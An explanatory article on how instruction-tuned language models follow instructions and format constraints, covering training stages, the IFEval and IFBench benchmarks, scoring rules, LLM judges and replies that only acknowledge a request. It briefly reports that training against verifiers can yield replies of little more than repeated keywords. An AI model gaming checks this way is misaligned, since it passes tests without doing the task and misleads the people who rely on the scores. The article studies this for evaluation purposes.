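# How well instruction-tuned language models follow instructions and output-format constraints

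## From text prediction to following instructions

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a user's message asks, in the form the user wants. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train the models behind chat assistants extensively to follow instructions, and on ordinary requests the models mostly do. They still fail in two ways. Sometimes the reply contains only an agreement to do the task, a discussion of it or a promise to do it later. Other times the model does the work but in the wrong format, such as a friendly paragraph where software needed a data record. These failures are not very surprising, because the first and longest stage of training teaches the models only to predict text.

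### The base model

That first stage is pretraining. The network processes an enormous body of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the goal is to maximize the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) across the corpus, where xₜ is the token at position t and x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and facts, but the training goal doesn't measure whether a text does what someone asked.

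*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the prompt "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". A base model may well continue it with "Give me a recipe for cake", because a list of similar requests is plausible text.

Their experiments suggest that the gap between predicting text and following instructions is narrower than this makes it look. Llama-2-7B, a small base model from 2023, won only 2.4% of comparisons against an instruction-tuned version of itself, as judged by another language model. But given an instruction and two good responses, one of them written for a different instruction, the base model assigned the matching response the higher probability 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version. The likely explanation is that the base model could already match responses to instructions, but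 assigned both responses a lower probability than some other continuation, such as another question.

These are old models, and the distinction between base and tuned models has since become less clear. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of models whose data and training steps are all public. They included instruction data in a middle phase of base-model training to prepare the models for later training.

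### Marking whose turn it is

According to Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates*, every chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. A conversation therefore has to become one string before the model can process it. A chat template joins the messages into this string, using special markers to show where each message starts or ends and which role it belongs to. The common roles are "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, and "system" for standing instructions that usually come first.

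The markers differ between models, even those built from the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base, but Mistral's format puts a pair of markers around each user message, while Zephyr's has a separate marker for each role. Using the wrong markers drastically reduces performance. Their wording seems to matter much less than their consistency. When Hewitt and colleagues replaced "user" and "assistant" with "A" and "B" in their own training format, their conclusions still held.

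For many models, the template also has to end with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If a developer leaves it out, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The developer's formatting mistake can then look like the model's failure to follow instructions, so it makes sense to rule this out first when testing an open model.

### The usual training sequence

Post-training is all the training a model receives after base training, and it is short by comparison. Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days of base training and about 9 days of post-training for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 thinking model. Post-training usually has three stages.

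Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the base model on instructions paired with good responses. The objective is the same as in pretraining, except that the loss is computed only on the response, so training raises log P(response | instruction). The resulting model treats the user's text as something to answer. The dataset can be small; Hewitt and colleagues used 1,030 examples.

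Preference tuning trains that model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other. The common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. DPO's predecessor used a separate reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts how OpenAI trained one to predict which of several responses people would prefer, then used it to train the 2022 model InstructGPT. Human judgment is no longer essential at this stage. For many of the Olmo 3 pairs, the developers took the better response from a large model and the worse one from a much smaller model. A judge tends to prefer the tuned model's replies, but they may not follow instructions more exactly.

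Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without example answers to imitate. It uses prompts for which a program can check the result, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass tests. The model writes several responses to each prompt, the program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method as a new final stage of training. RLVR makes a model pass the checks more often, but only if it sometimes passed them already. *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses this limit, explaining that reinforcement learning reshapes the attempts a model already makes and cannot reward one it never makes.

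Not all developers follow this sequence. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes going straight from instruction tuning to RLVR, on the grounds that every prompt in the data had an unambiguous check and a reward model would only add noise. Ettinger and colleagues also applied RLVR directly to their base model, as an experiment. People commonly call a finished chat model "instruction-tuned", so the term may cover any of several training histories.

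### The request and the constraint

Suppose a developer sends a model the notes of a meeting with the message: "Summarise these notes. Return valid JSON with two fields, title and summary." JSON is a plain-text notation for data with named fields, which nearly every programming language can read. The message has two parts. The request is the task, here to summarise the notes. The constraint is a condition on the output, here that it must be valid JSON with those two fields. A response can meet either without the other:

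| Reply | Request | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate summary in an ordinary paragraph | Met | Broken |
| Valid JSON with both fields, describing some other meeting | Not met | Satisfied |
| Valid JSON with both fields and an accurate summary | Met | Satisfied |
| A cheerful sentence agreeing to summarise the notes | Not met | Broken |

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, which defines precise instruction following as performing a task while adhering to one or more output constraints that software can check. The program that checks them is called a verifier and is usually a few lines of Python. For the meeting notes, it would parse the reply as JSON and compare the field names. It would pass the summary of the wrong meeting because it doesn't check the reply against the notes. Judging response quality, such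 as whether the summary is any good, takes a human reader or another model.

A request and a constraint can also conflict. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. A usable recipe would repeat words such as "the", "add" and "mascarpone", so the model has to compromise on either the recipe or the constraint. The researchers report that many models prioritise the recipe. A verifier would count that as a failure, though a cook might still find the recipe useful.

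### Action, form and procedure

A user may specify a procedure, meaning how the work must be done, as well as a task and an output format. In the message "Check the refund policy with the search tool first, then answer this customer, in under 100 words," answering the customer is the task, the word limit is part of the format, and searching first is the procedure.

In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) collected 2,163 prompt templates from open-source applications. A prompt template is a fixed text with gaps that the application fills in for each use. Of these templates, 86.7% included a directive, meaning the core task, 39.7% included an output format or style, and 27.5% included a workflow of steps to follow. The percentages are approximate because a language model did the labelling, and about 86% of its labels were right in a sample that two people checked.

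*AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark for models that use tools, similarly separates formatting constraints, such as JSON syntax and bullet points, from tool constraints. The tool constraints limit how the model may work, for instance by allowing only built-in Python functions.

Form, action and procedure need different evidence. Form can be checked from the reply alone. So can the action in some cases, such as when the task was to write something, but a reply that claims an email was sent doesn't prove that it was. The final text often doesn't show whether the model followed the procedure. A model that skipped the refund policy could still produce a polite, correct answer of 90 words, and only a record of its tool calls would show the omission.

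### When a program reads the reply

Programs generally can't ignore a stray sentence the way people can. If the model introduces its JSON with "Here is the summary you asked for:", a standard JSON parser stops with an error at the letter H, because valid JSON can't start with that letter. The application then receives nothing, though the summary itself may be flawless. Even when the JSON is valid, a program that looks up the field "summary" will fail if the model has named it "text". Developers often don't specify the names. In the collection of Mao and colleagues, 36% of the templates that asked for JSON listed no field names.

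The same researchers tested for stray text with 15 prompts that described the desired JSON in detail. Llama 3 70B returned only JSON in 40% of cases, and GPT-4o in 86.67%. Both reached 100% once the prompt forbade any other text. The test was small and both models date from 2024, but it shows that a model can produce the right object and still break the program that reads it by adding other text. The scoring was slightly lenient, because the researchers accepted JSON inside a labelled code block, which a strict parser would also reject.

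Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *We Need Structured Output*, surveyed 51 professionals who build prompts at a large technology company. Respondents described requesting several replies and checking them until they found a valid one, and writing special code to clean up the output. They wanted a sentiment classifier, for example, to return only "Positive", without an explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may conflict with training, since developers often tune chat models to be conversational and detailed.

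Toolmakers responded by adding ways to repair malformed output. *A Layered Architecture for Developing and Enhancing Capabilities* (2024) describes the example of LangChain, a widely used framework for building applications on language models. LangChain first offered parsers that extract structured data from a reply, and later added parsers that prompt the model again or try to fix the broken output.

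### How many constraints can a program check?

Much of the research on this subject relies on verifiers, so it matters how many of developers' requirements a verifier can check. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026), a benchmark of nested format constraints, cites a study of real developer prompts as finding that over 80% of output constraints are objectively verifiable. The paper lists required fields, format, length, and required or forbidden keywords as examples.

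The study they cite is a survey by Liu and colleagues, who spent two weeks in autumn 2023 asking users of their company's internal prompting tool for real cases in which constraining the output would help. They received 134 cases and sorted them into categories. Four of the categories are "low-level": a format or template (26.1% of cases), valid JSON (16.4%), a choice from a fixed list (23.9%) and length (16.4%). The survey did not analyse prompts and contains no figure of 80%, but these four percentages add up to 82.8%, which is probably where "over 80%" comes from.

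Adding up the low-level rows overstates their share, because one case could fall into several categories; all the rows together come to about 119%. The remaining rows, for matters such as style, topic and truthfulness, sum to 36.5%. If every case had at least one category, between 63.5% and 82.8% of cases involved a low-level constraint. Including keywords, which Liu and colleagues put under the other heading, would raise the share slightly. The survey therefore supports only the claim that a program can check most of the constraints that 51 people at one company said they wanted, which is weaker than the claim it is cited for.

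The share of constraints in real prompts that a program can check could be well below 80%, though neither of two collections of prompts settles the question. Mao and Chen examined 1,232 templates from public code, each with at least one explicit output constraint, but did not report what share of the constraints is checkable. About half the templates required a structure such as JSON, a list or labelled sections. The rest left the output as free text, in which a program can still count words or look for keywords. In the earlier collection by Mao and colleagues, exclusions were the most common type of constraint, at 46.0%. Some are easy to verify, such as a ban on any text outside a function call, but no short program can check others, such as an instruction not to make up an answer.

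## How compliance is measured

Most developers who publish figures on instruction following report a score on IFEval, a benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule). Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) to avoid the problems of other grading methods. Human grading was slow, expensive and hard for other teams to reproduce, and a language model used as a grader could make mistakes. IFEval tests only constraints that a simple program can check.

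### The IFEval prompts

IFEval has 25 types of constraint, each with its own verifier. Some types limit the length in words, sentences or paragraphs. Others require or forbid keywords, ban commas, require capital letters throughout, or specify a format such as JSON or a set number of bullet points. Many have adjustable values. For example, one prompt is for a blog post about sleeping well in at least 400 words. The benchmark stores "at least" and 400 with the prompt, and the verifier checks the reply's word count against them.

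Zhou and colleagues wrote the prompts by attaching one to three randomly chosen constraints to a basic request. They used a language model to find illogical combinations, which they removed, and to rephrase the remaining prompts. Then they checked and edited each prompt by hand, ending with 541.

Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, object that some of IFEval's constraints, such as a rule about how many words must be in capitals, are easy to measure but have little to do with real applications. They also count an average of only 1.54 constraints per IFEval prompt. A high IFEval score is therefore evidence that a model can follow a short list of simple rules, but the model could still lose track of a long list. Their own benchmark, MOSAIC, draws on 21 constraints from business writing, such as short paragraphs and a placeholder for the recipient's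 first name, and puts up to 20 of them in one prompt.

### Prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy

A verifier returns only pass or fail, and there are two natural ways to add up the results. Suppose there are N prompts and prompt i has nᵢ constraints. Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if the reply to prompt i passes the verifier for its constraint j, and 0 if it fails. Then:

Prompt-level accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ sᵢⱼ

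Instruction-level accuracy = (Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ) / (Σᵢ nᵢ)

The minimum in the first formula is 1 only when every constraint in the prompt passes, so a prompt fails if any of its constraints fails. The second formula gives the share of all constraints that pass. (IFEval calls a constraint an "instruction.") If a model satisfies the only constraint in one prompt and two of the three in another, its prompt-level accuracy is 1/2 and its instruction-level accuracy is 3/4. Prompt-level accuracy is usually more useful to a developer whose software needs every constraint to hold.

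### Strict and loose scoring

Each of these scores has a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring runs the verifier on the reply exactly as the model wrote it. Zhou and colleagues noticed that this failed some replies a person would accept. For instance, if the prompt requires an email to end with a certain sentence and the model bolds that sentence, the asterisks that mark the bold text prevent an exact match.

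Loose scoring checks several edited versions of the reply. The three possible edits are removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, removing the first line, and removing the last line. Applying or omitting each edit gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, including the original. A reply passes a constraint loosely if at least one of these versions passes it strictly.

It helps to score one reply by hand. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Japan, with the entire output in JSON and the word "Tokyo" included. The model replies with two lines. The first is "Sure, here is the answer:" and the second is {"capital": "Tokyo"}. The reply has no asterisks, so only four of the eight versions differ:

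| Version of the reply | Valid JSON? | Contains "Tokyo"? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | No | Yes |
| First line removed | Yes | Yes |
| Last line removed | No | No |
| Both lines removed | No | No |

Strict scoring uses only the top row, where the reply fails the JSON constraint and passes the keyword constraint. The reply therefore scores 0 at prompt level and 1/2 at instruction level. Under loose scoring, the version without the first line passes both constraints, so the reply scores 1 at prompt level and 2/2 at instruction level. Strict scoring is appropriate when an application sends the whole reply to a JSON parser, and loose scoring is appropriate when a person can skip the greeting or an application strips it.

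Loose scoring can also be too generous. Zhou and colleagues point out that a reply over its word limit may pass once its first line is removed. Their formula also tests each constraint separately, so a prompt can count as fully satisfied even though no single version of the reply meets every constraint. If the required keyword had been "answer", which appears only in the greeting, the unchanged reply would pass the keyword constraint and the shortened one would pass the JSON constraint. Zhou and colleagues recommend using loose scores only as a complement to strict ones.

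The choice of score can matter as much as a modest difference between models. In the original 2023 tests, GPT-4 got 76.89% at prompt level under strict scoring and 85.37% at instruction level under loose scoring, from the same replies. Later papers don't all choose the same figure:

- *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives only strict prompt-level accuracy.
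- *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) gives both strict scores.
- *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four, which for GPT-4 would have been 81.28%.
- *Jais 2* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred models, adds a rule of its own: a reply in the wrong language, or one that is incoherent or very repetitive, gets zero however many constraints it passes.

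An "IFEval score" is hard to interpret unless its source specifies which of these it is.

### IFBench and unfamiliar constraints

By 2025 IFEval had become too easy to distinguish between good models. Pyatkin and colleagues note that many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters. They suspected that models had learned the benchmark's 25 constraint types rather than a general skill. This was plausible because many developers generated training data specifically for precise instruction following. The report on Nemotron-4 340B, for example, describes building such data from IFEval's list of constraints.

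IFBench tests whether models' skill at following constraints carries over to ones they haven't practised. It has 58 new types of constraint, which the researchers wrote or developed from what users had tried with models. One requires twice as many declarative sentences as questions, and another requires at least ten palindromes. Others involve copying a given span of the prompt or producing a table of comma-separated values with certain columns. Apart from some self-contained tasks, the researchers attached the constraints to real user messages from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They used messages held out of the public release, so that models couldn't have trained on them. People then checked that each constraint made sense with its message, which left 300 prompts. The scoring follows IFEval, with strict and loose versions.

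Models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. The 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench, and two leading models of the time, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues attributed the gap to overfitting, meaning that the models had adapted to the familiar constraints and generalised poorly to others.

Overfitting probably explains part of the gap, but it's unclear how much, because the researchers also chose the new constraints to be challenging. Many of them would be harder than IFEval's even for a model that had practised neither set. For example, keeping a 2:1 ratio of sentence types takes planning across the whole reply, whereas leaving out commas doesn't. Separating the effects of novelty and difficulty would require new constraints that are as easy as the old ones. IFBench is still the better test of whether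 a model can handle a constraint its developers didn't anticipate.

### Judging what a program can't check

Both benchmarks leave out requirements such as "use a reassuring tone" or "support every claim with a reason". For these, researchers usually use another language model as a judge. The judge receives the prompt, the reply and a rubric, which is often a checklist with one entry per constraint. It marks each entry as satisfied or violated, and the reply's score is the share of entries it satisfied. Alternatively, researchers provide no checklist and have the judge give an overall score or choose the better of two replies.

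The judge may be wrong. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 judge models on 842 prompts with an average of 5.4 constraints each. Some prompts included earlier turns of conversation or a system message. Sixteen language models wrote the 6,011 replies. Where a prompt came with a checking program, the researchers used it to determine the correct marks. Otherwise, two people marked each reply independently, and a third settled disagreements.

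The researchers then measured whether the judges put replies to the same prompt in the right order. They counted one reply as better than another only if it satisfied every constraint the other did and at least one more, so the correct order didn't depend on how much weight each constraint deserved. They scored the judges with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. With checklists, the best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.609, while people who hadn't worked on the original marks reached 0.755. Leaving ties aside, this means the model ordered about 80% of pairs correctly and people about 88%. GPT-5.1 scored 0.525 and the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.395.

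Judges were much worse at noticing violations than at confirming success. The researchers measured each ability with an F1 score, which is high only if the judge finds most of the relevant cases and raises few false alarms. Some of the results were:

| Judge | F1 on satisfied constraints | F1 on violated constraints |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
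| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 |

The scores in the middle column make the judges look better than they are, because replies satisfied 74.6% of the constraints. A judge that marked every constraint as satisfied would score roughly 0.85 there, about the same as Llama 3.3 70B. A weak judge will therefore tend to overstate compliance.

Judges did comparatively well on numerical and format constraints, which a program could often have checked. They did worst, and fell furthest behind people, on style and on fitting a described situation, which need a judge. Wen and colleagues also found that replies from stronger models were harder to judge.

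Giving the judge a checklist helped, since DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 0.288 without one. Thinking mode and majority voting helped too. GLM-4.6, another open model, scored 0.422 with thinking mode on, 0.284 with it off, and 0.484 when the researchers took the majority verdict of five attempts. Newer models may judge better than the ones in this study. But people scored only 0.744 on violations, so some of the difficulty probably lies in the constraints themselves. A judge's score for "reassuring tone" deserves less trust than a verifier's count of bullet points, even when both appear as percentages in the same table.

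### Ten versions of each prompt

A model's score can be unstable even though a verifier always returns the same result for the same reply, because the model might reply differently to a slightly different prompt. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 48 IFEval prompts that set a word count. They varied the count from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make the model fail many of the prompts.

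Their main study extends all 541 IFEval prompts. For each one, a language model wrote nine variants, three of each kind:

- **Rephrasing** keeps the task and the constraints but changes the wording.
- **An added distractor** is one more compatible constraint, which the scoring ignores.
- **Reconfiguration** changes a value or the task. "At least 400 words" might become "around 450 words", or a prompt that requires JSON might ask for different content.

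Another language model screened out faulty variants, using the verifiers' code as a guide. It caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts in a test. The resulting benchmark is IFEval++.

Reliable@10 gives a group of prompts 1 point if the model passes the original and all nine variants, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average over the 541 groups. The test covered 46 models and used strict prompt-level scoring. GPT-5 did best, but its score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on reliable@10. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 61.6% to 27.9%, and Qwen3-0.6B from 58.0% to 22.2%. The rankings also changed. Gemma 3 27B was 17th among the 26 open models on the original prompts and 7th on reliable@10.

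These falls look worse than they are, because passing ten prompts in a row is harder than passing one even if the wording has no effect. Ten unrelated prompts, each with a 95.9% chance of success, would all pass only about 66% of the time. Dong and colleagues provide a fairer comparison for four models, which they also gave each original prompt ten times with random sampling:

| Model | Original prompt, once | Same prompt, all ten times | All ten related prompts |
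|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

Repetition alone accounts for a good part of the drop, and varying the prompt lowers scores by another 12 to 18 points. The comparison is rough because the main tests always used the most probable token instead of sampling.

Some of the remaining loss comes from harder tasks rather than changes in wording. A distractor gives the model more to do, and "around 450 words" is harder to satisfy than "at least 400". Only the rephrased variants isolate the effect of wording, and models did best on them. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings for 90.4% of prompts, compared with 86.5% for the distractor variants and 88.7% for the reconfigured ones.

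The drop from ordinary accuracy to reliable@10 depended heavily on the type of constraint. Averaged over six strong models, it was 3.1 points for prompts that asked for a title in double angle brackets, 35.7 for prompts that required JSON, and 41.0 for prompts that required capital letters throughout.

### One constraint in different words

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, isolated the effect of wording more carefully. They wrote 100 short factual or explanatory tasks, each with a required length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and worded each length requirement in six ways while keeping the task, number and verifier the same. Thirteen models from seven providers answered every version three times, producing 23,400 replies. The verifier counted every word of the visible reply, including any heading or introduction.

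The main results leave out two Gemini models. Their saved replies were only about three words long whatever the prompt required, and the researchers couldn't rule out a fault in how they had collected them. For the other eleven models, the share of replies with exactly the right number of words was:

| Wording (N is the required number) | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
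| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

The three lowest rows differ from the plain positive wording by more than chance would explain, and the other two don't. Two of the negative versions did about as well as the positive one, so negative wording is not the whole cause. In a further test on nine models, Zhan and colleagues compared positive wordings. "Answer using exactly N words" scored 54.9%. "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which puts the number at the end, scored 36.7%, close to the 33.8% for the worst wording in the table.

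Models reacted very differently to changes in wording. With "avoid using any number", Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 54.7% to 4.7%, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 82.3% to 79.0%. But Opus dropped from first to fifth of the eleven models with "Use no word count except N", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the lead. That wording also reversed the order of 24.1% of the pairs of models that had a clear order. A leaderboard based on one wording may therefore rank models partly by how well that wording suits them.

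The requirement seems to have been clear enough even in the odd wordings, though only five people checked this. They judged whether each of six wordings demanded exactly N words, and for every wording at least 90% of their judgments were that it did. All five agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" made this demand, yet that wording lowered the models' compliance by 12.2 points.

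The effect also appeared with other constraints. When a keyword had to occur exactly once, compliance across six models fell from 77.4% with positive wording to 44.3% with "avoid" wording. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, compliance fell only from 89.4% to 80.6%, so a looser target seems to reduce the effect.

For JSON the direction reversed, with 13.1% for the positive wording and 20.6% for the "avoid" wording. The difference came almost entirely from GPT-4o mini, which rose from 7.0% to 55.0%, while the other five models taken together hardly changed. Scores were very low partly because the whole reply had to parse as JSON. Most failures broke this rule, and the published examples include correct-looking JSON inside a Markdown code block. Some IFEval prompts expressly allow the backticks that create such a block, so "valid JSON" means different things in the two tests.

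The two studies differ on how much rewording matters, probably because they reworded different things. Dong and colleagues used natural paraphrases of constraints that models mostly satisfy. Zhan and colleagues used some awkward phrasings of an exact target that models often miss, with replies capped at 120 tokens and GPT-5.5's reasoning turned off. An ordinary paraphrase will probably lower a strong model's score by a few points, and an unusual phrasing of a difficult constraint can lower it far more. Zhan and colleagues suggest reporting the average over several wordings, the worst result and the gap between best and worst. For the six wordings in the table, these are 42.5%, 28.9% and 21.2 points. A developer who depends on one constraint could calculate the same three figures for the wordings users are likely to write.

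### What a pass shows

A pass means that one reply to one prompt met the condition in the verifier's code. This can be the right thing to measure when software will read the reply, provided the verifier is as strict as the software. For example, JSON that passes a strict parser in the test should also parse in the application.

Satisfying the constraints doesn't show that the model carried out the request. The reply "sure i can help with that" has no capital letters or commas, stays under almost any word limit and avoids most forbidden words, so it would satisfy several of IFEval's constraint types without answering anything. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that neither IFEval nor their extension of it checks whether the model did the task, and Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on verifiers can produce replies that are little more than repeated keywords.

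The verifier or the prompt can also be wrong. Dong and colleagues found a small number of faulty cases in IFEval and corrected them before running their tests. One prompt required at least four "#" characters, but the verifier could count only letters. Another asked for the letter "o" at least six times, but the verifier was set to check for fewer than six, so it failed replies that followed the prompt and could pass replies that didn't. A third told the model to repeat a sentence containing commas and to use no commas. No reply could do both, so failing that prompt gives no information about the model.

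## Replies that discuss the instruction instead of carrying it out

Suppose a user sends a chat model the message "Reply with only a whole number from 1 to 10." The model needs no tool, file or extra information, and any of ten short answers would be correct. If the reply contains no answer, the model has discussed or accepted the instruction without carrying it out, and the difficulty of the task doesn't explain the failure. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines a related problem in systems with tools, which promise an action without making the call that would perform it.

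### Six replies to one request

The replies in this table are made up, but they cover the main possibilities:

| Kind of reply | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 7 | The whole reply is one number in the range |
| Acknowledge-only | Sure, I can do that! | It accepts the request and contains no answer |
| Explanation | To choose a number, I would pick one at random. | It describes a method and contains no answer |
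| Request for material already given | What range should I use? | The prompt already answers the question |
| Restatement | You want a whole number from 1 to 10. | Its only numbers come from the prompt |
| Wrapped answer | Sure! My number is 7. | It fails a strict check, but a parser can extract one answer |

A strict verifier passes the first reply and fails the other five, so its results don't distinguish an acknowledgement from an answer wrapped in extra text. Researchers who want to separate the two usually try to extract an answer first, then classify the replies that don't contain one.

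It is easy to make mistakes when extracting answers to this request. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey responses, describes a parser that takes the first whole number matching one of the options. The parser can find an answer inside a sentence, but it would also read the restatement in the table as the answer 1. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), Weeber, Hinz and colleagues used more careful rules for their survey experiments, ignoring mentions of the scale's range and accepting a reply only if it made a single clear choice.

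Classifying the remaining replies takes a person or a language-model judge. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) defines six kinds of reply for its judge: answer attempts, clarifications, interrogations, discussions, hedges and refusals. A clarification is a reply of under 100 words with one specific question, and a discussion treats the user's question in detail without giving a final answer. *MAIGO* (2026) uses the same definitions. A reply like "Sure, I can do that!" doesn't fit any of them well, because it doesn't answer, ask, refuse or discuss anything in detail. A researcher who wanted to measure how often models only acknowledge an instruction would have to add a category. The judge would also need to check whether the prompt already contained the information a clarification asks for.

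Researchers can sort some errors automatically when they know the right answer. In *KCIF*, Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) listed plausible wrong outputs in advance, such as the label of a multiple-choice option instead of its text, and could classify about 80% of errors this way.

A reply can't be classified by its first word alone, since "Sure" could begin either an acknowledgement or an answer surrounded by extra text. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities are badly mismatched with what instruction-tuned models go on to write.

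### How often it happens

No published study seems to isolate how often chat models or base models only acknowledge an instruction. The closest measurement is in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026), which gave small open models almost the same request as the one above. The prompt asked for a random integer between 1 and N and ended "Reply with only the number."

Ansari mainly wanted to know which numbers the models favour, but first calculated how likely each model was to comply at all:

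P(bare number) = Σₙ P(n | prompt) × P(stop | prompt, n)

The sum runs over every number n from 1 to N. The first factor is the probability that the model writes n, and the second is the probability that it then stops. The second factor is needed because a model that has written "1" may continue to "17".

When N was 30, the chance of complying rounded to 100% for the tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and for two small tuned Gemma 3 models. But the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had only an 11.2% chance of giving a bare number from 1 to 10. Its most likely first word was "Sure", at 40.7%, followed by "Let" at 19.2% and "I" at 7.1%. These look like the beginnings of acknowledgements and explanations, but Ansari didn't classify how the replies continued, so many of them may have eventually given a number.

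Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens, made the model comply less often. With N at 30, the chance of a bare number fell from 21.1% at temperature 1 to about 15% at 0.7. If the model always picked its most likely token, it would begin with "Sure" every time.

Models could also fail at the end of the reply. When Ansari started the reply with "Answer: ", Mistral-7B-Instruct was likely to continue with a number but almost never stopped there. This measure is very strict, since even a full stop after the number counts as a failure. It also doesn't work in thinking mode, so Ansari turned thinking off. Qwen3 normally opens with a marker for its reasoning, so the chance that its output starts with a number is close to zero even if its final answer is just "7".

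These figures are not directly comparable with those for base models. The Gemma 2 base model with 2 billion parameters gave a bare number 96.1% of the time, and its tuned version only 0.2%. But the base model's prompt contained two worked examples, so it only had to continue the pattern, while the tuned model got no examples.

Weeber and colleagues provide a somewhat fairer comparison. They asked eleven base and tuned models questions such as how fair a person's wage is, and told them to reply with the number of an answer option. The base models gave a much larger share of invalid replies, even though their prompt ended with the words "My response number is". Many of these replies ignored the requested format, and others listed several options. A few of the tuned models' invalid replies were refusals, such as declining to make a hiring decision. Tuning therefore seems to reduce invalid replies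 overall. It may also change their form, since a base model that produces unrelated text isn't responding to the instruction.

Older experiments also report how many replies they had to discard, but each combines different failures:

- *Can LLMs replace Neil deGrasse Tyson?* (2024) found far fewer invalid replies from instruction-tuned models than from base models of the same size. It allowed only three tokens per reply, so a reply that began "Sure, the answer is" would be invalid whatever came next.
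- *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) discarded replies with fewer than eight usable coin flips. GPT-4 and the Llama models lost at most 10% at most temperatures, while GPT-3.5 and Qwen 2.5 lost 40–80%. Gemma 2 27B refused almost every time at low temperatures.
- *Characterizing Bias* (2025) had models choose a name from a list. With prompts in Simplified Chinese, 81.0% of replies from a model called Breeze were invalid, typically because it objected that it had too little information. ChatGLM-2 often gave several names, and 69.7% of its replies were invalid. The figure for GPT-4o was 2.0%, and all of those replies contained a name that wasn't on the list.

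Breeze comes closest to discussing the instruction instead of carrying it out. An invalid rate without a description of the replies could mean any of these things.

### Why a model might only acknowledge

One possible cause is ambiguity. "Reply with only a whole number from 1 to 10" could be a request for a number now or a rule for answering later questions, and "Understood" would be a sensible reply to a rule. Adding "Choose one now" to half the prompts would be an easy test, but nobody seems to have published the comparison. Ambiguity can't explain every case, because the smallest Qwen3 model still favoured "Sure" when Ansari's prompt began with a clear request, "Give me a random integer".

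Missing information is sometimes a good reason not to answer immediately. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) includes a system message that tells the model to ask about important factors the user left out, and otherwise to respond directly. The number request leaves nothing out, so under that rule the model should answer directly.

Another possible cause is training dialogues that open with acceptance. If thousands of the example responses used in instruction tuning begin with "Sure" or "Certainly", the model should learn to begin that way too. The evidence is indirect. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the tuned version of Gemma 4 31B put 99.5% of its probability on a single opening token when it solved school maths problems, while the base model spread its probability much more widely. Forcing the tuned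 model to begin with less likely tokens barely changed its accuracy, whereas the base model's accuracy fell from 70.0% with its most likely opening token to 55.3% with its twentieth most likely.

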